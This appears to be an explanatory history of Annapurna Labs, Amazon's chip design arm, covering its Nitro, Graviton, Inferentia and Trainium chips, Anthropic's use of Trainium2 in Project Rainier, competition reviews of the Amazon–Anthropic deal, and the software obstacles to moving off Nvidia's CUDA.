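# Annapurna Labs: the Amazon chip designer behind Trainium and much of Anthropic's compute

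## From Israeli startup to Amazon's first AI chips, 2011 to 2022

Annapurna Labs is Amazon's chip design arm. Two engineers, Nafea Bshara and Hrvoje (Billy) Bilic, started it in Israel in 2011, and Amazon bought it in 2015. It designs three families of chips for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing over the internet: Nitro for networking, storage and security inside the servers; Graviton for ordinary programs; and Trainium for artificial intelligence. *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article by Schultz on Amazon's own news site, reports that revenue from these chips passed a rate of $25 billion a year in mid-2026.

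### What an AI chip does

Annapurna is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* (Erlichman, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking office in Austin, Texas, with no clean rooms. Not having a factory saves a great deal of money, but design is still expensive. James Hamilton, the Amazon engineer who argued for the company's move into chips, wrote on his blog Perspectives that engineering a custom processor costs tens of millions of dollars and can easily run into the hundreds of millions. The cost is much the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so the work pays only for a company that will use a great many. A bug in a finished chip takes nine months to fix, Bshara said in GeekWire's *Inside the AI chip race*, because the factory has to make a new version.

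Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, and inference runs the trained model to answer requests. Engineers rate an accelerator's speed in teraflops (10^12 arithmetic operations a second) or petaflops (10^15). The rating depends on the number format, since a chip can usually process more 8-bit numbers in a second than 16-bit ones. It is also a maximum, which the chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough.

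How much a chip's arithmetic speed matters for a language model depends on the stage of inference. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it on many tokens (words or pieces of words) before fetching the next. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit at this stage. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed matters more. Suppose the weights fill 32 gigabytes and the memory delivers 820 gigabytes a second. Reading the weights once takes about 39 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 26 tokens a second, however many petaflops the chip has. Operators can generate more tokens from each read of the weights by serving many users at once.

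This is why modern accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, to hold the weights and working data. Memory on the processor chip itself, called SRAM, is much faster still but holds far less.

### A startup aimed at data centers

Bshara and Bilic met at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. Bilic had fled the war in Bosnia and reached Israel without money, according to *Nafea Bshara*, a 2022 profile in the Israeli business paper Globes. Bshara grew up in the Galilee and later worked at the chip company Galileo, which Marvell bought in 2000. Accounts of the founders differ. Goldman (2025), in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, calls them three veterans of Intel and Broadcom, which does not fit Bshara because Stanford's biography for one of his talks also places him at Galileo and Marvell.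 GeekWire lists Avigdor Willenz, a co-founder of Galileo, among Bshara's partners, while Globes describes him as the backer who supplied the first $20 million and brought in two former Galileo executives, Ronen Boneh and Manuel Alba. Bilic became chief executive and Bshara president. Arm, the British company whose processor designs Annapurna uses, was another early investor.

The name comes from a mountain in Nepal that the two men had planned to climb together as a test of their partnership. They founded the company before attempting the climb.

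Most chip companies were then focused on smartphones. Bshara and Bilic reasoned that the phones would need servers, and that nobody was doing much for servers. Bshara told Globes that the controllers in storage systems had hardly changed in 20 years. The founders borrowed working methods from software, assembling chips from reusable blocks. To reach mass production sooner, they also took on work that chip startups normally leave to others, such as packaging design, manufacturing engineering and quality control. The first chip came out within two years.

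Amazon was the obvious customer. In the fall of 2013, Hamilton had just written an internal paper for Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, arguing that without its own chips Amazon would lose control over its servers and their cost. A mutual friend introduced him to Bshara, and the two met in a Seattle bar, where Bshara showed him slides. Hamilton saw in them a basis for the next version of Amazon's networking chip. He also asked whether Annapurna could build a whole server processor on Arm's designs. Bshara said the market was not ready and later emailed him the reasons. According to GeekWire, the email convinced Hamilton that Bshara was not just telling a customer what he wanted to hear.

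Amazon bought the company in January 2015. Most reports put the price at $350 million, and Globes put it at $370 million. Abbott and Bizo gave a range of $350 million to $375 million in *Amazon’s chip deal highlights new exit ramp for silicon startups*. They compared the deal with Apple's $278 million purchase of the chip designer P.A. Semi in 2008, which brought Apple a team of 150. They noted that a startup that sells itself this way becomes an in-house design team and gives up its hopes of a wider market.

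Annapurna's Israeli base was in Yokneam, near Haifa, and its engineers developed Graviton in Haifa. The lab in Austin designs and tests AI chips, and other engineers work in Silicon Valley. Bshara remains at Annapurna, where he and Ron Diamant lead the engineers working on Trainium, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Peter DeSantis has overseen the chip group since Amazon moved it out of AWS in December 2025.

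### Nitro: moving the cloud's own work off the processor

A cloud company divides each physical server among several customers. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and a program called a hypervisor creates these machines and keeps them apart. In AWS's early years, the hypervisor, Xen, ran on the same processor that customers were paying to use, as did the software for monitoring and for handling customers' network traffic and disks. All this took up as much as 30 percent of a machine's resources, according to *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer.

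Amazon began designing a remedy in 2012. It moved the jobs one at a time onto separate cards with their own chips, and each new type of server carried the change a step further:

- The C3 servers of 2013 had a card for network traffic, with a chip adapted from a design by another company, Cavium. The number of data packets a machine could handle rose from 100,000 a second to a million.
- The C4 servers, which Amazon dates to 2014, were the first with an Annapurna chip. It took over access to Elastic Block Store, the disks that AWS customers reach over the network.
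- In the I3 servers of February 2017, a chip that Annapurna had developed inside Amazon took over the drives in the server itself. It could also encrypt data on its way to remote disks without slowing it down.
- With the C5 servers of November 2017, the cards took over the remaining input and output, along with the control software. Xen had almost nothing left to do, and Amazon replaced it with a small hypervisor that only divides memory and processor cores among customers.

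Several of these details come from a 2019 conference talk by the AWS engineer Anthony Liguori, which McLellan (2019) wrote up in *HOT CHIPS*. Liguori said AWS held back about 20 percent of processor cores to run the simulated devices up to the C3, and 10 percent with the C4. The blog's figure of 30 percent is probably higher because it includes management and monitoring. Gregg (2017), who used AWS from outside Amazon, traced the same shift from software to hardware in *AWS EC2 Virtualization 2017*, and a colleague of his had measured three million storage operations a second on the newer type of AWS machine.

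Customers also got steadier timing. One, which managed satellites, needed a response to every network packet within 150 microseconds. Under Xen some packets took milliseconds, while on the C5 the delays were close to those of a server with no hypervisor. For security, a separate Nitro chip on the motherboard now checks the server's basic software at startup and blocks unauthorized changes to it (AWS, 2024). Amazon's own staff can reach the system only through a restricted set of commands, and there is no all-powerful administrator account.

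Most usefully for Annapurna's later products, AWS could now replace the main processor in its servers. Liguori said that with networking, storage and security on the cards, AWS could use any processor that supports PCI, the standard connection between a computer's components. The servers no longer needed Intel's chips, so Amazon could use its own.

### Graviton

When Amazon did decide to build an Arm server processor, Hamilton reminded Bshara of what he had said in the bar. Bshara answered that the market was now ready. By his account in Globes, the team had first considered Intel's x86 design, but Intel then opened its design libraries only to a few large companies. Arm licensed its processor cores to anyone who paid, and it was already investing heavily in faster ones. Volume was a major reason for Hamilton's interest in Arm. Some 90 billion Arm processors had shipped, mostly in phones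 and small devices, and he believed that high volume lowered the cost of a chip more than anything else.

Amazon announced Graviton in November 2018. The chip had 16 cores, and customers could immediately rent all or part of it in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Amazon (2018) advertised costs up to 45 percent lower than on its other general-purpose servers for "scale-out" work, meaning jobs such as web serving that divide easily among many small machines. The photo-sharing company SmugMug reported saving 40 percent. Its software was mostly written in PHP, and PHP code moves easily from Intel chips to Arm chips such as Graviton.

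These savings applied to work that suited the chip. Hamilton conceded that a single Graviton core was generally slower than an Intel one and that the chip would not replace the processors used for most scientific computing. He also explained that a cheap processor does not by itself make a cheap server, because the processor may be as little as a quarter of the total cost, and then even a free one would save only 25 percent. Over the years he had modeled the cost of every Arm server chip on the market and found it hard to get an interesting improvement out of them. So the 45 percent, which compares what customers pay, probably owes something to the rest of the server and to the price Amazon chose to set. Amazon also claimed in its release, incorrectly, that Arm processors were now available in the cloud for the first time. Sverdlik (2018) pointed out in *AWS Launches Cloud Instances Powered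 by Custom Arm Chips* that AWS was the first of the cloud giants to rent them out but not the first provider.

Still, Amazon had shown that it could design a processor, install it in its own data centers and rent it out for less than the Intel machines beside it. It did not have to pay another chip company's profit margin or persuade any server maker to adopt the chip. By 2022, after two more versions, Graviton was earning AWS about $5 billion a year, according to a report in The Information that Globes cited.

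### Inferentia, Trainium and the NeuronCore

Bshara recalled that the team had settled on two products at the same time, a server processor and a machine learning chip. The machine learning chip, Inferentia, was for inference only. Amazon announced it in the same month as Graviton, and customers could rent it a year later.

Its basic unit is the NeuronCore, which later Amazon AI chips use in revised forms. AWS's *NeuronCore-v1 Architecture* describes three main engines and a block of SRAM. The tensor engine multiplies matrices. The vector engine handles operations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as adding up a row of numbers. The scalar engine handles operations in which each result depends on one input, such as the exponential function. In the first version, the scalar engine performed 512 operations per clock cycle. Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative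 AI* explains that the engines can work on different parts of a network at the same time. For example, the tensor engine can multiply the next block while the scalar engine finishes the current one.

The NeuronCore's SRAM is "software-managed", meaning that the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets in advance what data to load and when. In an ordinary processor, fast on-chip memory works as a cache, and the hardware predicts which data the program will need next. Software management works well for neural networks because most of their steps are known before they run, and the chip needs no circuitry for prediction. However, a poor compiler leaves the engines idle until their data arrives.

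Nvidia's GPUs started out as graphics chips, and since 2017 the company has added new units for AI with each generation, according to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026). Amazon designed Trainium for AI from the beginning, organizing it around blocks of matrices. *AWS Challenger* adds that this design used to make the software a huge challenge, which customers encountered in the Neuron SDK, Amazon's compiler and tools for these chips.

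Each Inferentia had four NeuronCores, which together performed 64 teraflops at 16 bits, or 128 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers. It had 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory rather than HBM, with a bandwidth of only 50 gigabytes a second. AWS offered a way to split a model across several cores, with data passing from one to the next, which helped keep response times short. The largest Inferentia server held 16 chips.

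Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was a natural first user of Inferentia because it answers enormous numbers of short requests and people notice delays. Comparing Inferentia with Nvidia's chips, Bshara said a more general-purpose chip could do the job, but at a higher price and with longer waits. Amazon also used Inferentia for search and recommendations in its store, according to Goldman.

Trainium followed in 2020, although customers could not rent it until 2022. It was Amazon's first chip for training, the area where Nvidia was strongest. AWS's *Trainium Architecture* lists two second-version NeuronCores, which together perform 190 teraflops at 16 bits, and 32 gigabytes of memory delivering 820 gigabytes a second. (The decode example above uses these memory figures.) Amazon put 16 of the chips in a server, for about 3 petaflops at 16 bits, and linked them directly through NeuronLink, since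 chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. The Nvidia V100 GPUs that AWS began renting out in late 2018 already had 32 gigabytes of memory each. Amazon's selling point was a lower cost for the same work. As late as 2025, analysts told Goldman that Amazon's AI chips tended to be a generation behind Nvidia's in performance.

Trainium's memory was a large advance over Inferentia's, though. By rough arithmetic, Inferentia had to perform about 1,200 operations on each byte it fetched from main memory to keep its engines fully busy at 16 bits, while Trainium had to perform only about 220. In decode, each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per user, which comes to one operation per byte for each user. Trainium would therefore have to serve about 220 users together to reach its full arithmetic speed, and Inferentia about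 1,200. A small model can avoid the problem by keeping its weights in SRAM, but a large language model is far too big for that.

Inferentia2, which customers could rent from 2023, brought the same improvement to the inference line and was nearly the same chip as Trainium, in a different server. Its two cores are the same version as Trainium's and have the same rated speeds, and it has 32 gigabytes of HBM, four times the memory of its predecessor. AWS describes the original Inferentia's links as running between cores, but Inferentia2 also has direct links between chips, at 384 gigabytes a second for each, so a model too large for one chip can be spread over several.

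Timing was part of the difficulty. Bshara told Globes in 2022 that a chip can take more than two years to develop and then stays on sale for about three years, so designers have to guess what customers will want up to five years ahead. This was harder for machine learning, which was changing much faster than ordinary computing. In late 2023 Bshara named Airbnb, Snap and the software company Sprinklr as outside customers using Amazon's AI chips at large scale. But Daniel Newman, who runs the analyst firm Futurum Group, told Goldman in 2025 that Inferentia and Trainium had so far done best inside Amazon.

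## Trainium2, Anthropic and Project Rainier, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The deal made Anthropic the most important outside customer for Amazon's AI chips. Over the next two years, Anthropic's engineers worked on Trainium's software, and Amazon built a cluster of nearly half a million chips for Anthropic to use.

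### The first $8 billion

Amazon paid $1.25 billion at the start and the other $2.75 billion in March 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the deal that year, and its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes both payments as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The shares would carry no voting rights. In November 2024 the companies announced another $4 billion, which brought the total to $8 billion and left Amazon a minority investor, according to Anthropic.

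In return, Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's chips. Amazon announced that Anthropic would train and run its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, but Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* said the company planned to use the chips "in addition to existing solutions". That left room for other suppliers such as Google, whose TPUs Anthropic also uses. By November 2024 Anthropic was also calling AWS its primary training partner. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Amazon's announcement that he looked forward to training the company's most advanced models on Trainium.

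Anthropic also promised to offer its future models through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to Claude and other companies' models, and licensed the models to Amazon for Amazon's own products. Amazon gained the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA describes the computing, Bedrock and licensing terms as non-exclusive, so Anthropic could buy computing and sell Claude elsewhere.

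Much of the money was due to return to Amazon. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied this deal and two similar ones. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites press reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. That equals Amazon's whole first investment and excludes any commitment that came with the second. The staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might be a way for cloud companies to limit their losses. One unnamed cloud company had noted internally that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its AI partner ran short of money. Amazon still had to pay to build and power the machines, so the returning money was not all profit.

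### What co-development meant

Anthropic said in November 2024 that its engineers write their own kernels for Trainium. These are small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Most customers leave kernels to the compiler in Amazon's Neuron SDK, but an engineer who knows exactly what a model will do next can often plan memory use better than a general-purpose compiler. Engineers can write kernels with Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface, which gives them direct access to the chip's instructions. Anthropic has also contributed to the Neuron SDK.

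Anthropic also tells Annapurna how Trainium performs when training Claude, and Annapurna uses this feedback to design later chips. Amazon said that by April 2026 the two engineering teams were in touch almost every day, about everything from small optimizations to the architecture of the next generation. Because chips take so long to develop, Anthropic probably had little influence on the basic design of Trainium2, which customers could rent from December 2024. Its advice probably mattered more for the chips that followed.

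Outsiders can't easily tell how much Amazon gained from this. FTC staff found that a participant in at least one of the three partnerships had estimated an improvement in price for performance from designing chips together. They also found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training only on a competitor's chips. But the staff removed the companies' names, and Microsoft and Google were also designing AI chips, so these findings may not be about Amazon.

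### From one chip to an UltraCluster

Trainium2 has eight NeuronCores. Each has the tensor, vector and scalar engines of the first version, plus a programmable engine for custom operations. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists speeds of 1,299 teraflops at 8 bits and 667 teraflops at 16 bits. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM and 2.9 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which is three times the memory and 3.6 times the bandwidth of the first Trainium. It is 3.4 times as fast as the first chip at 16 bits and 6.7 times as fast at 8 bits. The 8-bit gain is larger because the first chip ran 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit.

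Trainium2 consists of two processor pieces and four stacks of HBM on a shared base, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis put its power use at about 500 watts and confirmed its memory bandwidth of 2.9 terabytes a second. It added that some of the chips carry a faster type of HBM, which AWS uses firmware to limit to the same speed.

AWS also advertises higher speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some weights because they are zero, but its figures for these speeds are inconsistent. *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*, an AWS blog post from the launch, gives 5.2 petaflops per chip, about twice the figure in the technical documentation. The ordinary, "dense" speeds are the same across AWS's pages.

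A large model needs many chips, and Amazon joins them in stages:

| | Trainium2 chips | Peak speed at 8 bits | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.3 petaflops | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Server | 16 | 20.8 petaflops | 1.5 TB | 46.4 TB/s |
| UltraServer | 64 | 83.2 petaflops | 6 TB | 185.6 TB/s |

Inside a server, NeuronLink connects the 16 chips in a four-by-four grid. Chips on opposite edges are also connected, so data can reach any chip in at most four hops. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists 1,024 gigabytes a second of NeuronLink bandwidth for each chip. These links carry the most demanding traffic. When several chips share the matrices of one layer, each calculates only part of the answer, and they have to combine the parts before the model can continue, which happens many times for every token.

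An UltraServer consists of four such servers. NeuronLink connects each chip to the chips in the same position in the other three servers, forming a ring with 256 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per chip. A model that is too big for one server, or runs too slowly on it, can therefore run across all 64 chips without sending its data through the ordinary network switches.

Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network joins UltraServers into a larger cluster called an UltraCluster. Each server has 3.2 terabits a second of EFA bandwidth and each UltraServer 12.8, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*. That is 25 gigabytes a second per chip, about a tenth of the NeuronLink bandwidth between servers and a fortieth of that within a server. Engineers usually arrange training so that this slower network is enough. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on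 different data, then exchange the resulting corrections to the weights once per training step. Nvidia's systems also have less bandwidth over longer distances. SemiAnalysis gives an H100 GPU 450 gigabytes a second to its close neighbors and 50 to the rest of a cluster.

At the launch, Amazon (2024) advertised 30 to 40 percent better performance for the price than its servers with Nvidia GPUs. In the announcement, Amazon did not name the models or tests behind this figure. Other customers were slower than Anthropic to commit.

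### An example of decode

A made-up model shows how these speeds affect an answer. Suppose the model has 100 billion active weights, meaning the weights it uses for a given token, and runs on the 16 chips of one server. Each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte). Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The numbers here do not describe any version of Claude.

Each chip has to read 6.25 gigabytes of weights for every token, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds at 2.9 terabytes a second. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations in all. At 1.3 petaflops per chip, the server can do this in about 0.01 milliseconds. So the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the user gets at most about 460 tokens a second.

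Batching, or serving many users together, changes the balance, because the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows:

| Users in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Maximum tokens a second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 ms | 0.01 ms | 460 |
| 32 | 2.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 15,000 |
| 224 | 2.2 ms | 2.2 ms | 104,000 |
| 448 | 2.2 ms | 4.3 ms | 104,000 |

The table is based on the assumption that the chips read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed. Up to about 224 users, each new user adds almost no time. Beyond that, calculating takes longer than reading, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

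Real servers do worse than this. The chips also have to store intermediate results for each conversation, which users cannot share, and read them again for every new token. If each of the 224 users had one gigabyte of such data, the server would read 324 gigabytes per token instead of 100. That would take 7 milliseconds, and memory would again be the limit. Exchanging data between chips takes additional time. In a model that uses different weights for different tokens, a batch may also need far more than 100 billion weights.

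During prefill on the same server, by contrast, the arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 19 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 2.2 milliseconds.

An operator can spread the model over more chips for users who need faster responses. Across all 64 chips of an UltraServer, reading the weights takes about half a millisecond, but the chips have to exchange more data.

### Project Rainier

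In December 2024, alongside the general release of Trainium2, Amazon announced Project Rainier, a planned UltraCluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Amazon promised more than five times the exaflops (10^18 operations a second) that Anthropic had used to train its then-current models. This figure compares computing speed; the total computation in a training run also depends on how long the run lasts.

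Construction had already started in September 2024 on 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Within seven months, seven of the 30 planned buildings were running, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Each building covers more than 200,000 square feet. The finished campus is to draw 2.2 gigawatts, as much as about 1.6 million homes. To save water, the data centers use outside air for cooling. According to Amazon, they use no cooling water from October to March and need it for only a few hours on an average day in the warmer months.

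In late October 2025 Amazon declared Project Rainier fully operational, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Their combined peak speed is roughly 650 exaflops at 8-bit precision. At 500 watts each, the chips would draw about 250 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. The 2.2 gigawatts planned for Indiana could therefore power far more equipment than the cluster had at launch.

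Accounts of the launch differ on where the chips were. SiliconANGLE placed nearly 500,000 in the seven Indiana buildings and expected more than a million there by the end of the year. Amazon described the half-million-chip cluster as spread across several U.S. data centers, including one in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Its forecast of a million was for all the Trainium2 chips running Claude, inside the cluster or elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

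Amazon's announcement describes the cluster as tens of thousands of UltraServers, but half a million chips would fill only about 7,800. Amazon may have meant ordinary 16-chip servers, of which there would be about 31,000.

It is also uncertain whether Rainier was the largest AI cluster in the world. Amazon called it one of the largest at launch, but wrote in April 2026 that it had been the largest when it opened. The answer depends partly on whether chips in several data centers count as one cluster and whether size is measured by number of chips or by computing power.

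### Claude on Trainium2 in Bedrock

Anthropic uses Trainium2 for inference as well as training. According to AWS, when the chip became generally available, it was already running a fast version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in Bedrock. Bedrock also offered a fast version of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B on the same chips. Both were meant for customers who cared most about response time.

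Amazon had not used its AI chips at this scale before. During its most recent Prime Day sale, it had used more than 80,000 Inferentia and first-generation Trainium chips for Rufus, its shopping assistant. It now planned to give Anthropic several times as many, partly to serve Claude to Bedrock's customers. Tens of thousands of companies were using Claude through Bedrock in November 2024, and more than 100,000 were by April 2026.

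Amazon said Trainium handled most of Bedrock's inference by then. This claim covers all the models on the service, so it does not show what share of Claude's answers came from Trainium. Anthropic also serves Claude outside Bedrock, on several kinds of chips.

### The competition reviews

Britain's CMA opened its investigation in August 2024. Amazon replied that the partnership did not "raise any competition concerns or meet the CMA's own threshold for review" (TelecomLive, *UK starts probe into Amazon’s AI partnership with Anthropic*, 2024). The CMA closed the case on September 27 because the deal did not qualify as a merger it could review.

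Under section 23 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if two companies have "ceased to be distinct", which can happen when one gains material influence over the other's policy. The target must also have a UK turnover above £70 million, or the companies must together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the country. The CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and that no available measure gave the companies a 25 percent share.

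So the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon had consistently denied. The CMA noted that an AI developer's dependence on a cloud company for computing could create such influence in some circumstances, and that Amazon's right to advise Anthropic's managers could add to it. Amazon welcomed the decision for "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction", according to Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) records its November decision that Google's partnership with Anthropic also did not qualify for investigation.

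Anthropic was smaller at the time of the turnover finding. By April 2026 its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year worldwide, so a similar deal would probably meet the turnover test today.

In the United States, the FTC had ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report that raised several concerns about competition, though it did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The concerns included that a cloud company might favor its partner when chips were scarce, leaving other AI developers short, and that it could use what it learned about its partner's models, finances and customers to build competing products. Amazon, for example, sells its own models alongside Claude on Bedrock.

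The concern closest to Annapurna's work was lock-in. Only AWS offered Trainium, and the Neuron SDK works only with Amazon's chips. A developer that left AWS would therefore have to move its data and rewrite the software that deals directly with the chip. By this reasoning, the kernels that make Trainium efficient for Claude also make it harder for Anthropic to leave. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need to build AI.

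FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to this part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson supported publishing the facts about the deals but called the section on possible harms speculation. He argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions, and pointed out that the staff themselves had excluded an analysis of the effects on competition from the report's scope.

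The companies defended the deals largely by pointing to their structure. At least one had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud spending were separate decisions made by different teams. The FTC staff were not convinced, because internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company had listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

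Anthropic has a better answer on lock-in, because it kept using other suppliers' chips and by 2026 was selling Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's. Still, its spending commitments to AWS have grown from the reported $4 billion over five years to more than $100 billion over ten years in the April 2026 agreement.

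## Customer reluctance, better software and Trainium3, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's deal with Amazon committed it to using Trainium, but AWS's other large customers were free to choose, and most kept renting Nvidia's GPUs. In 2023 those customers used Trainium 0.5 percent as much as Nvidia's chips, and Inferentia 2.7 percent as much. These figures come from a confidential Amazon assessment from April 2024. Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* draws partly on that assessment.

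### What customers complained about

The percentages make Amazon's chips look a little worse than they were. Amazon's spokesperson told Business Insider that AWS had been installing GPUs for a decade, so Nvidia was bound to have a very large share of use. Trainium2 was also not yet available. But some customers had looked at Amazon's chips and turned them down. Meta and Netflix would not "even consider" training on Trainium without support for fully sharded data parallel, a training method that divides a model's weights among many chips so that no chip has to store them all. Some users of Inferentia told Amazon that the chip, which it sold mainly on cost, was behind Nvidia's GPUs in cost efficiency as well as performance.

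Snowflake, a data company and major AWS customer, trained its Arctic language model on Nvidia H100s rented from AWS. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that Snowflake had built the model's software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that switching risked unexpected results. A failed training run can cost far more than a cheaper chip saves. Amazon's own retail team also used Nvidia GPUs in early 2024 to build an image-generation model.

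Amazon was short of Nvidia chips at the time and wanted to move customers to its own. Some of its largest customers refused, which delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk.

Business Insider obtained more internal documents in 2025, this time with complaints from AI startups. Telecom Live's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s* summarizes them. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, found both the first Trainium and Trainium2 "underperforming" Nvidia's H100, and complained of frequent service disruptions and "extremely limited" access to Trainium2. Annapurna was investigating the performance problems but had made little progress. Stability AI, which makes image generators, had similar concerns. In response, Amazon said it was grateful for the feedback.

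Cohere's finding on speed is unsurprising, since an H100 is rated at about 990 teraflops at 16 bits, against Trainium2's 667, and has slightly more memory bandwidth. Amazon argued that Trainium2 did more for each dollar, and in 2025 it offered large discounts to strengthen that argument, as McLaughlin and Gardizy reported in *Amazon Undercuts Nvidia With Aggressive AI Chip Discounts*. The Trainium2 shortage probably arose because Anthropic was taking hundreds of thousands of the chips.

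### Why leaving CUDA was hard

Nvidia launched CUDA in 2006. It includes a programming language, libraries of ready-made kernels, and tools for finding errors and delays. Code written in CUDA compiles into instructions for Nvidia's GPUs and runs only on them.

Most AI developers write little CUDA themselves. They use PyTorch, a Python library in which multiplying two matrices takes one line, and PyTorch calls a suitable kernel. In principle, a developer can recompile a program made only of standard PyTorch operations for another chip. But fast programs often contain custom CUDA kernels, which someone has to rewrite, and may depend on other libraries that assume an Nvidia GPU. The developer then has to check that the model still learns as before. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Races to Beat Nvidia and Google with Trainium3* points out that Amazon's chips lacked the extensive libraries that let Nvidia's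 customers get started quickly.

The Neuron SDK takes a PyTorch program through several steps:

1. It records the program's operations as a graph, which shows which results each operation needs.
2. The compiler simplifies the graph and merges neighboring operations, so that results can stay in SRAM instead of going out to HBM and back.
3. It cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for the chip's engines, assigns the work to the engines and schedules each transfer between HBM and SRAM.
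4. It writes out a finished program, which Neuron's runtime software loads onto the chip.

The third step greatly affects speed. Suppose a program multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The tensor engine can take a tile of at most 128 by 128 numbers from one matrix and 128 by 512 from the other, so the job requires 8,192 tile multiplications. At 16 bits, the two matrices occupy 67 megabytes, which is more than a single core's SRAM can hold. A good order of work lets the chip load a tile once and use it many times, instead of repeatedly fetching it from HBM while the tensor engine waits.

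The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which Anthropic's engineers can use for their kernels, is a Python-like language in which the programmer chooses the tiles, decides when to load them and where to keep the results, and picks the engine for each instruction. This work can be worthwhile for a company with its own kernel engineers and a huge computing bill, but a small startup would usually rather rent a GPU.

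Amazon has tried to increase the number of people with these skills. Its $110 million Build on Trainium program, announced in November 2024, gives university researchers computing time on Trainium, including on a research cluster of up to 40,000 chips. The researchers can use NKI to program the chips directly.

### Native PyTorch

Until 2026, PyTorch programs reached Trainium through PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that collected operations into a graph and compiled and ran them only when it reached a marker in the code. Researchers had to add these markers throughout programs written for GPUs. They also had to switch to special versions of PyTorch's standard tools for dividing work among chips, including the fully sharded method that Meta and Netflix had asked for.

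Amazon's new software, TorchNeuron, makes Trainium an ordinary PyTorch device. It supports "eager" mode, in which each operation runs immediately, so a researcher can stop a program halfway and inspect the numbers. PyTorch's own compile command produces a faster version of finished code. In the simplest case, adapting a GPU program only requires changing the device name from "cuda" to "neuron".

*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis engineers spent a couple of weeks using TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for training large models, on Trainium3. They called the experience great but ran into "a couple of bugs" and judged the software nowhere near as mature as Nvidia's CUDA. They preferred Amazon's profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing over time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. Amazon was using up to 80,000 processor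 cores to run automated tests of the software.

According to Chen and Patel, Trainium had done better in inference than in research because a company that serves a model runs the same architecture for months and has time to tune the kernels by hand. Researchers try many architectures, most of which they soon abandon, and need nearly every PyTorch operation to work the first time. A trial of a couple of weeks can show that ordinary code now runs, but not how often a training run on thousands of chips will fail over several months.

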